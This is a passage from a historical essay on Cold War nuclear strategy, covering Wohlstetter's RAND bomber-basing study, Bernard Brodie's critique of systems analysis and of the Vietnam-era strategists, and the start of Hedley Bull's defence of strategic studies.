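| Overseas bases farther back | Fewer Soviet aircraft can reach them | Longer flights, and still too little warning of an attack |
| American bases, refuelling in the air | Bombers stay far from the enemy | Very large numbers of tanker aircraft |
| American bases, refuelling on the ground overseas | Bombers stay far from the enemy most of the time | Brief exposure at each stop |

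### Counting the effects together

The best choice of base depended on four distances: from the base to the targets, to good places to enter Soviet airspace, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields from which the enemy could attack. A base that is well placed for one of these is usually badly placed for another, so Wohlstetter and colleagues tried to measure their combined effect on the cost of destroying a fixed set of targets.

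The team found that the cost of air refuelling rose steeply with distance. At a radius of 3,600 nautical miles, a B-47 force with tankers cost three times as much as one operating within its own range, and at 5,200 it cost ten times as much. Each additional tanker extended the range by less than the one before. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15% to the cost of buying a wing of B-47s and operating it for three years. They calculated that a summer campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

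The choice of base also affected losses in the air. Bombers that depended on tankers would take the short northern routes, where they had less darkness to hide them in summer and the Soviet Union could concentrate its fighters. With refuelling stops around the Soviet periphery, some bombers could approach from the south at night, and the defenders would have to spread their fighters out.

Losses on the ground could be worse. The team estimated that 120 Soviet atomic bombs used against the American bases in 1956 could destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away and keep losses below 20%. But many of the American bases were too near the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning, and overseas bases would hardly ever have enough time.

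The planners could have defended the overseas bases better. Extra radar, interceptors, blast protection and similar measures would add 30% to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35%, so they would double the proportion of bombers that survived (1.30/0.65 = 2). An official who looked only at how many aircraft his budget would buy would have rejected these defences.

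Even so, the cost of the improved overseas system depended heavily on what the enemy could do. Against 30 Soviet bombs it cost less than the air-refuelled system and more than the ground-refuelled one, but against 120 it cost about as much as the air-refuelled system. The bases farther back did worst because they required long flights and were almost as vulnerable as the closer ones.

The ground-refuelled system was much less sensitive to the size of a Soviet attack. Bombers would spend only two or three hours on a refuelling base near enemy territory, at irregular times, and there would be many more bases than they needed, so a doubled Soviet attack would mostly hit empty runways. The team recommended operating from the United States and refuelling on the ground overseas, with some tankers to supplement the bases and insure against their loss. It also recommended better radar coverage and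 faster evacuation at home.

Early in the study, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) had raised one serious consideration in favour of overseas bases in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*. Over the same number of weeks, bombers based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many raids as they could from home. In the final report, the team replied that even if overseas bombers flew twice as often, the recommended system would still destroy targets faster for the same budget, because more of the money would go to bombers that survived to fly. This does not quite answer the objection, since the reply assumes a smaller advantage than the one Wohlstetter and Rowen had estimated was possible. But the team also had reason to think that frequent raids would matter less in an atomic war, where one bomb could do what had taken many raids in the Second World War.

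### How much the Air Force changed

In his letter, Wohlstetter described in detail how the Air Force received the study. He and his colleagues gave 92 briefings, and a committee of the Air Staff spent months reviewing a draft of the final report. Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, adopted the main recommendation in its emergency war plan in October 1953, and the Air Force Council endorsed it in November. The command held exercises in 1954 and 1955 to test and improve the new method. Wohlstetter put the saving at about $9 billion in 1953 dollars.

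He was writing more than thirty years later, in a quarrel about his own importance, so his account is worth checking against earlier documents. A 1956 RAND report confirms that General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had asked for faster work in 1952 and that the team briefed the results extensively. Wohlstetter and his colleagues were more cautious about the outcome in the base study itself, writing in April 1954 that the Air Force "appears to contemplate" operating some of its medium-bomber wings from the United States. They attributed the change in plans to the growing Soviet atomic stockpile, and noted that the Air Force had already planned to use its heavy bombers in much the way they recommended.

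None of this contradicts the letter, and a contractor may have thought it tactful to let the client take the credit. But it leaves unclear how much the Air Force would have done anyway. Wohlstetter's $9 billion figure can also only be an estimate, because it compares the new system with one that the Air Force never completed.

Most of the fuller accounts come from Wohlstetter or his admirers, including Zarate and Sokolski, who say that many officers resisted the findings at first. Herken, who was not an admirer, reported that the Air Force had not entirely ignored the danger to its bases. He also described a 1955 briefing that General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, angrily cut short. Wohlstetter replied that this briefing never took place and that LeMay had adopted the recommendations a year and a half earlier. Marc Trachtenberg, an independent historian, called *The Delicate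 Balance of Terror* "probably the single most important article in the history of American strategic thought", but his praise concerns Wohlstetter's influence on ideas rather than on air bases.

The writer Thomas Powers took a middle position in the same 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books. He thought the civilians dominated public debate but were deluded if they believed they ran nuclear policy, because officers closely guarded the actual war plans. He wrote that the strategists might have "put the occasional toe into those waters". Powers and Wohlstetter could both be largely right, since a command can take advice about where to park its bombers without letting civilians choose the targets. Zuckerman's stronger claim, that such work had no real effect on nuclear forces, is hard to maintain if even half of Wohlstetter's dates are correct.

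### What the Air Force could check

The Air Force was well placed to judge much of the study. Its officers knew what fuel cost in Greenland and how long a crew took to get a B-47 into the air. If the team had got either wrong, somebody at one of the 92 briefings would probably have noticed. The exercises could also show whether a wing could land at a refuelling base, take on fuel and leave within three hours.

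A separate team led by R. L. Belzer investigated how vulnerable the bombers were on American bases and confirmed the result. Green found this kind of replication impossible with Kahn's casualty figures.

Mathematics was a fairly small part of the work. Wohlstetter recalled in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* that his study of the 1950s force used some equations simple enough to solve on a slide rule and some Monte Carlo models, which simulate an event many times with random variations. He thought such models were useful only alongside detailed evidence, because costs and losses did not follow smooth curves.

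The team also made forecasts about technology that could be checked against later events. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the protection they had just recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade. Wohlstetter later said that this estimate and a similar one about how long underground silos would remain adequate had both turned out well. He limited such work to about ten or fifteen years ahead, partly because a new weapon usually took that long to go from a proven principle to widespread use.

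Soviet forces were harder to study. Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they had "no reliable knowledge" of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. They dealt with this partly by testing a range of attacks and partly by choosing doubtful assumptions that worked against their own conclusion. For example, they may have overestimated Soviet defences close to the targets relative to the fighters farther out. A lower estimate would have made the air-refuelled system look even worse, so any such error could not have produced the result.

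This method answers much of what Green said about arbitrary assumptions. If one system costs three times as much as another even when the analyst resolves every uncertainty in its favour, he can choose between them without knowing the exact assumptions. But he has to know which system each assumption favours, and he can adjust only the assumptions he has thought of. Wohlstetter told an audience in 1958 that complaints about the assumptions in systems analyses were "sad to say sometimes quite well founded". In his outline for the same lecture, he noted that such studies seldom gave the enemy full freedom to respond.

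The ranking could also have changed under different conditions. Most of the calculations used a single set of industrial targets. The team conceded that overseas bases had an advantage in slowing an advancing Soviet army, because commanders could adjust their raids more quickly. This exception matters because Wohlstetter said in 1985 that the targets came from the need to defend Western Europe. Overseas bases would also have looked better if the Soviet atomic force had turned out much smaller than expected. The team reasonably replied that refuelling bases could become operating bases if necessary, but gave no calculation to support this.

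### From airfields to deterrence

The main recommendation depended on Soviet capabilities, but it was largely independent of what Soviet leaders wanted. The Air Force had already decided to buy a force that could destroy a certain set of targets while under attack. If one basing system could do that for less money, it was the better choice whether the chance of war was 1% or 50%.

Wohlstetter said in The New York Review of Books that he and his colleagues had not started with the second-strike theory of deterrence, and that it "grew out of this empirical study" of bomber bases. That is probably how the theory arose, but it doesn't follow that the study supports the theory in the way that it supports the recommendation about bases.

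A government can use the study to estimate how many bombers would survive a surprise attack. If the team's estimates are applied to a force of 1,500 aircraft, roughly 300 would survive without adequate warning and more than 1,200 with it. But the study can't be used to determine whether 300 would be enough to deter an attack. The team judged each system by its ability to destroy 80% of a set of industrial targets, but a Soviet government might be deterred by the likely loss of Moscow and Leningrad.

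The critical-risk formula shows that the deterrent effect of better basing depends on the attacker's critical risk, which Strategic Air Command could not learn from any exercise. Suppose Soviet leaders put the chance that the United States would retaliate, if it could, at 50%. If better basing raises the chance that enough bombers survive from 20% to 80%, the probability of retaliation rises from 10% to 40%. An attacker whose critical risk is 5% was already deterred, and one whose critical risk is 50% would attack in either case. The new bases change the decision only for an attacker whose critical risk is between 10% and 40%.

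Wohlstetter and his colleagues warned in their next study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), that the weaknesses they had found did not mean a Soviet attack was imminent. In a passage that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, they wrote that this was "a matter of Soviet intention rather than Soviet capability". But they also thought it would be a very large gamble to assume that the enemy would never take risks. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter argued that a government facing disaster might find even a nuclear attack less dangerous than doing nothing.

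His main historical example was Pearl Harbor, which his wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, had studied closely. In 1941 Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of Japan's naval staff, compared his country to a patient who would waste away without surgery but might die from it. The example shows that a government can knowingly take a terrible gamble, which refutes the view that deterrence works automatically. It doesn't show how often governments do so, and Japan's leaders did not expect atomic bombs on their cities within hours of the attack.

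Blackett found the scenario implausible. He thought a Soviet first strike would be sane only if it were nearly 100% effective, and he saw no convincing evidence that the Soviet Union could achieve that. In 1962 he added that Wohlstetter had apparently never imagined being the person who had to order such an attack. Wohlstetter replied, in effect, that governments do not always act sanely. Neither man could point to a test that would have settled the question, and Wohlstetter's knowledge of tankers and runways gave him little advantage over Blackett in answering it.

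The plan to evacuate the bombers raised both kinds of question. Wohlstetter and colleagues proposed that the bombers should take off automatically whenever radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, with the threshold perhaps set low enough for this to happen two or three times a year. The Air Force could time the take-off in drills, but it could not find out how a Soviet officer would react in a crisis when hundreds of American bombers left the ground. The 1956 study recommended a procedure called Fail-Safe, under which bombers would return from a set point unless they received an order to go on. This made it less likely that the Americans would start a war by mistake, but they could still only guess how the take-off would look from Moscow.

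Wohlstetter's work on bases was a good reason to think him careful and honest, and to listen to him on the next question about aircraft or missiles, but a much weaker reason to accept his view of what would deter the Soviet Union. Officers with relevant experience could correct him about bases, and did so for months. He could have been badly wrong about deterrence for decades without finding out, because the absence of a Soviet attack was equally consistent with a delicate balance and a sturdy one.

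He applied a similar standard to other people. According to Zarate and Sokolski, he objected to distinguished scientists who argued about nuclear policy from scientific authority instead of scientific investigation. His essay "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (1963) was about their reputation. In the same year he urged extreme scepticism whenever "sweeping predictions on any subject come tied to a prescription". This was a fair reply to Blackett and Zuckerman, whose achievements in the Second World War did not make them experts on the motives of governments in the Cold War. It applies equally to Wohlstetter, whose own achievement was a study of bomber bases.

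Secrecy made the difference harder for the public to see. Wohlstetter wrote nothing for a general audience for nearly eight years, and when he published *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1959, he gave the general theory but left out the team's findings about the weaknesses of actual bases. Readers therefore could not tell which of his statements rested on years of work with the Air Force and which were his judgement of how a desperate government would behave.

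## Brodie's turn against quantified strategy

Most critics of the strategists wrote from outside the profession, but Bernard Brodie had helped to found it. In 1945, while teaching at Yale, he published what was, by his own account, the first analytical paper on the military implications of nuclear weapons. He worked at RAND from 1951 to 1966, much of that time alongside Wohlstetter, and then taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1949 he asked strategists to learn from economics, and by 1971 he was complaining about the economists. Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Rise of the Civilian Strategists*, a thesis that quotes Brodie's papers at length, shows that his views changed less than this suggests.

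### Borrowing from economics

Brodie wrote "Strategy as a Science" (1949, reprinted in Mahnken and Maiolo's *Strategic Studies*, 2008) against the "principles of war" that officers learned at war colleges. A Canadian list of ten such principles explained "economy of effort" as a balanced employment of forces and a judicious expenditure of resources, to achieve an effective concentration at the decisive time and place. Brodie objected that the whole problem lies in words like "balanced" and "decisive". A commander can't learn from the principle what those words mean in his situation, and if he already knows, he doesn't need it. Slogans could also do damage. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral Halsey, who had learned never to divide the fleet, took ninety ships to chase sixteen weaker ones and neglected his other tasks.

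Brodie thought economists had better tools, such as marginal utility, which is the benefit of one more unit of something. He proposed calling a force balanced when the last addition to each part of it is about equally useful. Suppose the Air Force could destroy five more targets with another $100 million of bombers, and the Navy could destroy eight more with another $100 million of aircraft carriers. The government should then buy carriers until spending more on them would add no more than spending the same amount on bombers. The Navy had reasoned like this in 1944, when it cut submarine production because its submarines had sunk so many Japanese ships that they were having trouble finding targets.

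The Navy had reasoned much worse about anti-aircraft guns. Before Pearl Harbor, it gave each battleship just enough guns to cover every quarter of the sky, without asking what one more gun would add. More than a year after the attack, it decided to install as many as a ship could carry. Brodie admitted, though, that the concept of marginal utility would not have helped if officers had still undervalued each gun. He already understood in 1949 that an economic concept can show an analyst which values to compare but can't supply them.

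According to Mahnken and Maiolo, the article set the agenda for much of the early work on nuclear strategy, including its preoccupation with game theory and systems analysis. Brodie's own proposal was more modest. He wanted planners to establish "orders of probability" for different kinds of war, which seems to mean a rough ranking, and he did not suggest assigning a utility to the destruction of a country.

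### What research cannot settle

Brodie had doubts about measurement well before his quarrel with the systems analysts. Brodie (1956), in *Scientific Progress and Political Science*, told an audience of natural scientists that the few attempts he had seen to put political science into mathematical symbols seemed "forced, perverse, and usually ludicrous". He made an exception for statistics. He also thought that some of the most important policy questions were "not in any direct way researchable". An analyst could study related questions or look for historical analogies, but these analogies were less useful the newer the situation was. An official could accept or reject the analyst's opinion only by intuition about how good the analyst was.

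In September 1962 Brodie applied these doubts to escalation, the process by which a limited war becomes a general one. He wrote a fourteen-page RAND paper for an Army general leading a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In passages that Zellen quotes, Brodie argued that even a great deal of thought was unlikely to yield usable figures for the probability of escalation. Except in a few cases that were virtually certain or almost impossible, he said, an honest analyst had to make do with phrases like "rather probable".

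Brodie's example was Schelling, who had written that using nuclear weapons on the battlefield would raise the chance of general war "by an order of magnitude". Brodie, who admired Schelling, said Schelling meant this rhetorically and not as a factor of ten. If the chance was 4% without nuclear weapons, a factor of ten would make it 40%, while "greatly increases" might mean only 10%. A president who would accept a 10% risk to avoid losing West Germany might well refuse a 40% risk.

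Words are not obviously better than numbers, because one official may take "rather improbable" to mean 10% and another 35%. Brodie knew this, and complained that writers had overused the available adjectives and tended to choose stronger ones than they could defend. He proposed stating the grounds for a belief as explicitly as possible. For example, some people thought the first use of a nuclear weapon would shock an enemy more than anything else in a limited war. Others remembered the German breakthrough in France in 1940 and doubted it. Neither side could prove its view, but if both gave their reasons, a reader could at least see that they were relying on different memories.

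Brodie also objected to the claim that the Soviet Union would not do something in a war because it would be against Soviet interests. He thought the outbreak of war usually showed that somebody had already acted irrationally. Emotion could matter even when a leader behaved sensibly. Brodie considered President Truman's decision to fight in Korea in 1950 both emotional and highly rational. Truman probably had several rational responses open to him, and emotion largely determined which one he chose. If so, an analyst who assumes leaders are rational can rule out some options but often can't predict which of the others they will choose.

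In "The American Scientific Strategists" (1964), Brodie still credited the civilian strategists with all the distinctively modern concepts of military strategy. He agreed with Wohlstetter that game theory itself was of little use, and valued only the habit of asking how the enemy would respond. He thought the trouble with the scientific approach was that analysts too often failed to follow it and were tempted "to pretend to analytic objectivity where it has ceased to operate".

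Most of the leading strategists had trained as economists, and Brodie's one serious complaint was that some of the most famous knew amazingly little about even the First World War. He blamed this on the disdain that people in a highly developed science tend to feel for other fields, which he called "a grave intellectual fault, but a very common one".

### How an idea wins a small circle

Robert McNamara, president of the Ford Motor Company until he became Kennedy's secretary of defence in 1961, brought several of these economists into the Pentagon. William Kaufmann, a political scientist who helped to write McNamara's speeches, published an admiring book about his policies in 1964. Brodie (1965), in *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*, was fairly relaxed about McNamara's enthusiasm for cost-effectiveness analysis. He remarked that comparing cost with effect must be nearly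 as old as war. McNamara might overrate how reliable such analysis was, but Brodie thought this "something marginal, not basic".

He was much more worried about McNamara's push to build up conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Europe. He traced the policy to a close-knit group that had formed around Wohlstetter at RAND, two of whose members, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven, had joined McNamara's staff. Brodie suspected that McNamara had hired them for their skill in systems analysis, and that they "just happened" to hold a strategic philosophy unrelated to that skill. On this account, McNamara trusted their views on war in Europe because they were good at comparing weapons, much as readers of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* might have trusted Wohlstetter's views on Soviet intentions because he knew about bomber bases.

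Brodie had some evidence that the policy did not come from calculation. In January 1963 McNamara implied to one congressional committee that NATO's conventional forces should be able to contain almost any non-nuclear Soviet attack. Three weeks later he told another that these forces were meant to deter only small-scale aggression. The two aims would require armies of very different sizes, and a systems analyst can't say how many divisions to buy until someone has chosen one of the aims. Brodie also asked what the United States would have done about the Berlin Wall with ten or twenty more divisions in Europe.

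Brodie then tried to explain why so few Americans had criticised the policy in print. Few people produced the country's leading strategic ideas, and "they all know each other personally". An idea could therefore seem overwhelmingly accepted when it had persuaded only a small group with similar experience. Military officers had doubts but were under orders. The European allies did object, though he thought their reasons were more political and economic than intellectual.

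Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of accepting a bad idea. If they judge it independently, the chance that all five accept it is about 0.2%. If four of them trust the fifth, the chance is 30%. An official who hears the same advice from all five can't tell which case he is in unless he knows how they came to agree.

Brodie believed that influential ideas rarely arise in several places at once. When a British air marshal assured him that the Royal Air Force did not get its bombing doctrine from the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, Brodie replied that the two doctrines were too alike in detail not to have a common source. This seems too confident, since two air forces with similar new aircraft could easily reach similar conclusions. Brodie's belief also doesn't fully fit the build-up of conventional forces. He reported that Kennedy wanted to rely less on nuclear weapons partly because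 he feared their spread, and that the former secretary of state Dean Acheson wanted larger armies to push the Russians out of East Germany. Both men probably supported the build-up for their own reasons, even if they took the details from Wohlstetter's group.

Brodie repeated the argument more bitterly in 1971. McNamara's "court", he wrote, had absorbed a large share of the available talent, and the few dissenters outside it were easily drowned out. He believed he had been the only American to oppose the conventional build-up in print. He had evidently forgotten his own review, where he guessed that a critic of the build-up whom Kaufmann had left unnamed was "perhaps" Henry Kissinger. His argument about the small circle still holds despite this exaggeration, because two or three critics would have been very few for such an expensive policy.

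### Small nuclear weapons

Brodie's alternative to large armies was much more controversial. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966) he proposed that NATO should rely on tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons for use on or near the battlefield. He thought the nuclear balance had become so stable that neither superpower could convincingly threaten all-out war. If Soviet troops attacked anyway, he wanted NATO to explode a few small weapons, under tight control but sooner than the attackers expected. He expected the Soviet leaders to see that the Americans were at least as willing to take risks as they were, and to stop. In 1959 he had held nearly the opposite view, writing that a "vast watershed" separated using nuclear weapons from not using them, and that anyone who wanted to limit war should preserve it.

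Fred Iklé, who had earlier written on negotiation at RAND, reviewed the book together with one by Kahn. Zellen quotes much of the review. Iklé asked why NATO needed tactical weapons if the purpose was to demonstrate resolve, since one long-range bomb on a military target might do this as well and be easier to control. He also pointed out that the enemy might neither fire back nor stop. If Soviet tanks kept advancing after the demonstration, NATO would have to lose the battle or use more weapons. But tactical nuclear forces are vulnerable, so whoever strikes them first on a large scale gains a real advantage. As the fighting grew, each side would have more reason to strike first.

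Brodie could say that nuclear threats had worked in Europe for years. Iklé compared this reasoning to that of a man who walks across thin ice and wants to do it again because it went so smoothly. Iklé described the prevailing picture of nuclear war as "a house of cards with one untested hypothesis piled upon another", and thought that only the physical effects of the explosions were fairly certain.

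Iklé's objection is especially awkward for Brodie because his book contained so little mathematics. In 1962 Brodie had warned that opinions about escalation usually came from intuition, which differed from one person to another. Four years later he recommended a policy that depended on how Soviet commanders would interpret a few nuclear explosions while frightened. An analyst who said there was a 90% chance that the commanders would stop would have had no better grounds, but readers might have questioned the basis for that number sooner.

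Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, makes a related criticism in *Brodie's Weakest Book* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), arguing that governments that have misunderstood each other badly enough to start a war are unlikely to understand each other better after a nuclear explosion. Krepon quotes the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote in 1962 that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons is obvious but the line between ten kilotons and twenty is not. Schelling had reached the same conclusion from his work on tacit bargaining.

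Two younger colleagues at RAND, Alton Frye and Seyom Brown, criticised the idea while Brodie was working on it. Brown told him, "It's difficult to expect policymakers to have the courage of your convictions." Krepon and Frye both remember Brodie recanting in a later talk, though Krepon could not find the source. If he did recant, it is to his credit, but the evidence is what two people remembered decades later.

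### Vietnam

The Vietnam War turned Brodie's reservations into an attack. In autumn 1971 the British strategist Colin Gray published "What RAND Hath Wrought" in *Foreign Policy*. Gray thought the theorists had needed to assume rational "strategic men" to build their theory, but that this assumption proved fatal once they began to prescribe policy. In his view, they had overestimated how easily theory could be applied in practice. He argued that "the prophets became courtiers" by going to work for the government, and that the country had been relying on ideas from the 1950s for several years. He nevertheless thought they had understood Vietnam well enough in theory, but had failed to tell the government forcefully that the task was too great.

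Brodie answered in the next issue with "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" He was one of the strategists Gray had named, and he conceded that they had failed. But he thought Gray had praised the wrong thing. Brodie wrote that he knew of none of them who had expressed misgivings about President Johnson's course by the end of 1965. In his view, they had failed to see that the task was too great, rather than seeing it and keeping quiet, and at the level of theoretical understanding "their error was total".

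Brodie's best example was the strategists' advice to keep American ground troops out of North Vietnam. They said that China would then stay out of the war and the United States could fight on its own terms. Brodie thought they were probably right about China. But because no army would invade North Vietnam, it could fight as much or as little as it liked and recover whenever it needed to. Both sides recognised the limit and it held, much as limited-war theorists had said it could, and the United States lost partly because of it.

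Brodie was equally scornful of talk of demonstrating America's "superior resolve", since nobody had asked whether the United States would have more resolve than its enemy, or deserve to. Suppose North Vietnam would accept 200 units of loss to win and the United States would accept 40. A bombing campaign that inflicts 100 units will not make North Vietnam give up, however efficiently the Air Force conducts it. Analysts can compare the cost of inflicting those 100 units with different aircraft, but to judge whether the campaign is worth starting, they need to know how much loss North Vietnam would accept, and they would have to study Vietnamese politics and history to find out.

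Brodie's words suggest that he blamed the attention that systems analysis received for the defeat in Vietnam. Zellen reads the article as squarely blaming systems analysis itself, but Brodie wrote that it had "just about zero relevance to everything concerned with Vietnam", so it can hardly have caused the defeat directly. McNamara loved graphs and dismissed political intuition as "poetry". At RAND, people who could handle mathematical symbols quietly enjoyed higher status than those who studied politics, and some who might have become good political analysts gave up studying politics. Brodie recalled that when an excited participant at a 1960 conference wanted to apply the new techniques to foreign policy, Hitch replied that they seemed better suited to managing traffic on the George Washington Bridge.

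Brodie attributed "at least 95 percent" of the failure to American incomprehension of the war's politics, above all in trying to prop up a corrupt and unpopular government. He could not measure this, and presumably meant the figure as Schelling had meant his order of magnitude. The underlying claim is plausible, but economists' lack of political knowledge explains only part of what happened. Brodie admitted that political scientists who specialised in foreign policy and in particular regions had failed too.

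Brodie's own training had not protected him either. Krepon quotes a sentence from the 1966 book in which Brodie suggested that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" early in the war might have gone far towards defeating the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, without large numbers of American troops. No weapon could have made the South Vietnamese government popular. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books introduced the same book by complaining that even the best defence strategists too often discussed strategy outside its political context. Brodie deserves some credit for writing in March 1965 that Americans did not want to fight another war like Korea, but he used this to argue for threatening to use nuclear weapons.

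Brodie also disagreed with Gray about the remedy. Gray wanted scholars to keep a greater distance from power, while Brodie advised younger ones to take a government post if they could get one, because they would learn how officials made decisions. He rejected Gray's contrast between scholars, who pursue truth, and advisers, who look for workable policies. In strategy, he wrote, "truth is sought in the pursuit of viable solutions", and a theory that nobody could apply would have no purpose. He thought strategists should judge their theories as physicists do, by whether they agree with the world.

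Not everyone at RAND thought the war called for a large change of course. *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*, a RAND paper replying to a different critic of the war, argues that the remedies proposed at the time, including isolationism, would be far worse than the problems they were meant to solve and would make nuclear war more likely.

### What Brodie kept

Brodie still wanted to keep the systems analysts. His advice in 1971 was to "preserve and cherish" them but "avoid the genuflections". Choosing among weapons that do not yet exist would be terribly wasteful without their methods, he wrote, but choosing weapons is only part of strategy. In his last major book, *War and Politics* (1973), he called systems analysis RAND's outstanding contribution to strategic thinking.

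Brodie also defended civilian strategists against the generals who wanted to get rid of them. Curtis LeMay had complained about armchair strategists who lacked "facts and seasoned judgments". Brodie replied that no officer had any experience of thermonuclear war either, and that experience of command is not much help in choosing a missile for use ten years later.

In 1973 Brodie rejected the hope of a "true science" of strategy with permanent and meaningful principles. He wrote that people who wanted one showed "a basic misunderstanding of their subject". In his 1949 article "Strategy as a Science", he had already attacked officers for relying on permanent principles. The larger change was that he looked to economics for help in 1949, and in 1973 to history and to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* (1832) treats war as a continuation of politics.

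Brodie took from Clausewitz the idea that a government must know what a war is for and be ready to ask whether to go on fighting. The question of a war's purpose would have been a very good one to ask in Washington in 1965. He thought that readers of Clausewitz gain better judgement rather than a set of rules. He complained that economists were usually very weak in diplomatic and military history and rarely realised how much this mattered. But history is a less reliable guide to nuclear war, which has so little history, and Brodie himself had said in 1956 that analogies lose their value as the situation becomes more novel. He considered this objection in 1973 and dismissed it because, he argued, even nuclear strategy is a branch of politics.

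Brodie never gave up on deterrence. In his final article, *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* (1978), he described it as still the dominant concept of nuclear strategy. He also quoted, with some satisfaction, his own 1946 argument that the United States must protect its ability to retaliate, and that superiority in numbers might count for little once each side could devastate the other.

Brodie rejected Wohlstetter's claim that the nuclear balance was delicate, partly because of the numbers. The United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles. Brodie thought a Soviet planner would be optimistic to expect fewer than 200 or 300 of them to survive a well-coordinated attack, even by missiles much more accurate than the Soviet Union then had. The land-based missiles carried only about 23% of American strategic warheads. Another 7,000 to 8,000 were on submarines and bombers, and an attacker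 would have to destroy nearly all of these at the same time.

Brodie also thought that leaders have strong inhibitions against taking monumental risks, and that Wohlstetter had not described any motive strong enough to overcome them. An attack without a preceding crisis had never happened in modern times, and he considered one too unlikely to justify spending much money to guard against it. The Virginia Quarterly Review quotes his view that deterrence works well partly because of "the lurking fear" that it might fail. In terms of the critical-risk formula, he believed the critical risk for Soviet leaders was very low, so even a small chance of retaliation would deter them.

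Brodie may well have been right, but he had no better way than Wohlstetter to test a belief about Soviet leaders. The attack on Pearl Harbor came after months of crisis, which is consistent with his point about warning, but it still surprised the American commanders there. Brodie's own standard, set in 1971, was that a strategic theory has to agree with events. Vietnam had painfully tested the ideas about limited war, but no event had tested deterrence so clearly. In a more sympathetic article in 1977, Gray observed that the long absence of fighting between the superpowers might reflect the quality of the theory, but that nobody could be certain.

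### Was it resentment?

A less flattering explanation for Brodie's criticism is his disappointment at not getting a post in the Kennedy administration in 1961. Zellen draws here on Newell Bringhurst's biography of Brodie's wife, the historian Fawn Brodie. Kennedy had praised Brodie's book *Strategy in the Missile Age*, and Brodie hoped for a post, but McNamara recruited several of Brodie's RAND colleagues and passed him over. Brodie blamed Wohlstetter, who he said had gathered a "veritable court" of people "not quite of the first rank intellectually". Bringhurst gives other reasons for the rejection, including Brodie's disagreement with the new officials about tactical nuclear weapons and his reputation as a loner. One observer recalled a "savage temper and a bristling ego", especially when Brodie thought others were stealing his ideas.

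Brodie hardly hid his feelings. In his review of Kaufmann's book he wrote that most people try to influence their government and "as likely as not envy those who succeed". In 1971 he said he would not have felt sullied by an invitation to join McNamara's circle. He had been touchy about credit for years. In 1957 he complained to an editor that Kissinger had left Brodie's article on limited war out of a bibliography, and suspected "petty motives".

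The dates do not fit this explanation very well. In 1956, five years before McNamara passed him over, Brodie already doubted that mathematics could do much for political science. In 1964 and 1965, when the disappointment was fresh, he praised the scientific strategists and treated the overvaluation of cost-effectiveness as a minor fault. He became harsh only after the failure in Vietnam. He had also left RAND by then, which may have made it easier to describe it as a court and its hangers-on. But he had publicly opposed his colleagues' policy on conventional forces while he still worked there.

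Brodie's resentment probably explains some of his tone, and perhaps why he chose Wohlstetter's group as his main target. It is also a reason to discount claims that rest on his word alone, such as his account of who had higher status at RAND. But it doesn't affect whether North Vietnam benefited from its sanctuary, or whether McNamara gave Congress two different reasons for wanting more divisions. Gray, who had no such grievance, also thought the strategists had relied too heavily on an economic model of conflict.

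Brodie's colleagues were generous to him but mostly did not take up his argument. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, ranked him first among the originators of the profession, in time and in distinction, and credited him more than anyone else with teaching the others to think about survival in a world with nuclear weapons. The historian Michael Howard wrote in 1992 that Brodie and Wohlstetter "had little time for one another", and thought their work was the most likely to last. In March 1978, eight months before Brodie died, Dennis Ross, a former graduate student then working in the office of the secretary of defence, wrote to thank him for his last article. Ross said that his new surroundings encouraged narrow operational thinking, and that Brodie's teaching kept him from straying too far into "strategic fantasy".

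## Hedley Bull's defence of strategic studies and later repairs to the theory

Hedley Bull wrote the most considered defence of the strategists, although he shared many of their critics' doubts. An Australian, he had taught at the London School of Economics and worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office. Arms Control Wonk's *Hedley Bull* (2012) describes him as probably the least well-known founder of modern arms control theory. In 1966 he attacked the scientific approach to international relations, including game theory and Schelling's theory of bargaining. He thought its practitioners had cut themselves off from history and philosophy, which made their view of the subject "callow and brash". *English School Diaries* (2021) recounts that he also thought most other opponents of the approach knew little about it and were acting on "feelings of aesthetic revulsion against its language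 and methods".

### What Bull granted and what he rejected

Two years later, in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) answered critics of the strategists' methods, usefulness and even integrity. He thought some of the attacks too "scurrilous" to deserve a reply, but took four charges seriously.

The first criticism was that strategists ignore morality, which Bull rejected. John Garnett's textbook chapter *Strategic Studies and Its Assumptions* quotes his view that strategists are "neither any less nor any more sensitive to moral considerations" than other educated people in the West. Strategy is about fitting means to ends, so Bull thought a strategic argument could properly leave morality out, as long as governments did not decide on strategic grounds alone. Garnett adds that nobody thinks doctors who study cancer are in favour of it. But doctors do not recommend cancer, whereas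 many strategists recommended threatening to kill civilians. Garnett concedes that this is a moral position, as Green had argued, so Bull's reply defends the strategists' characters better than it defends their advice.

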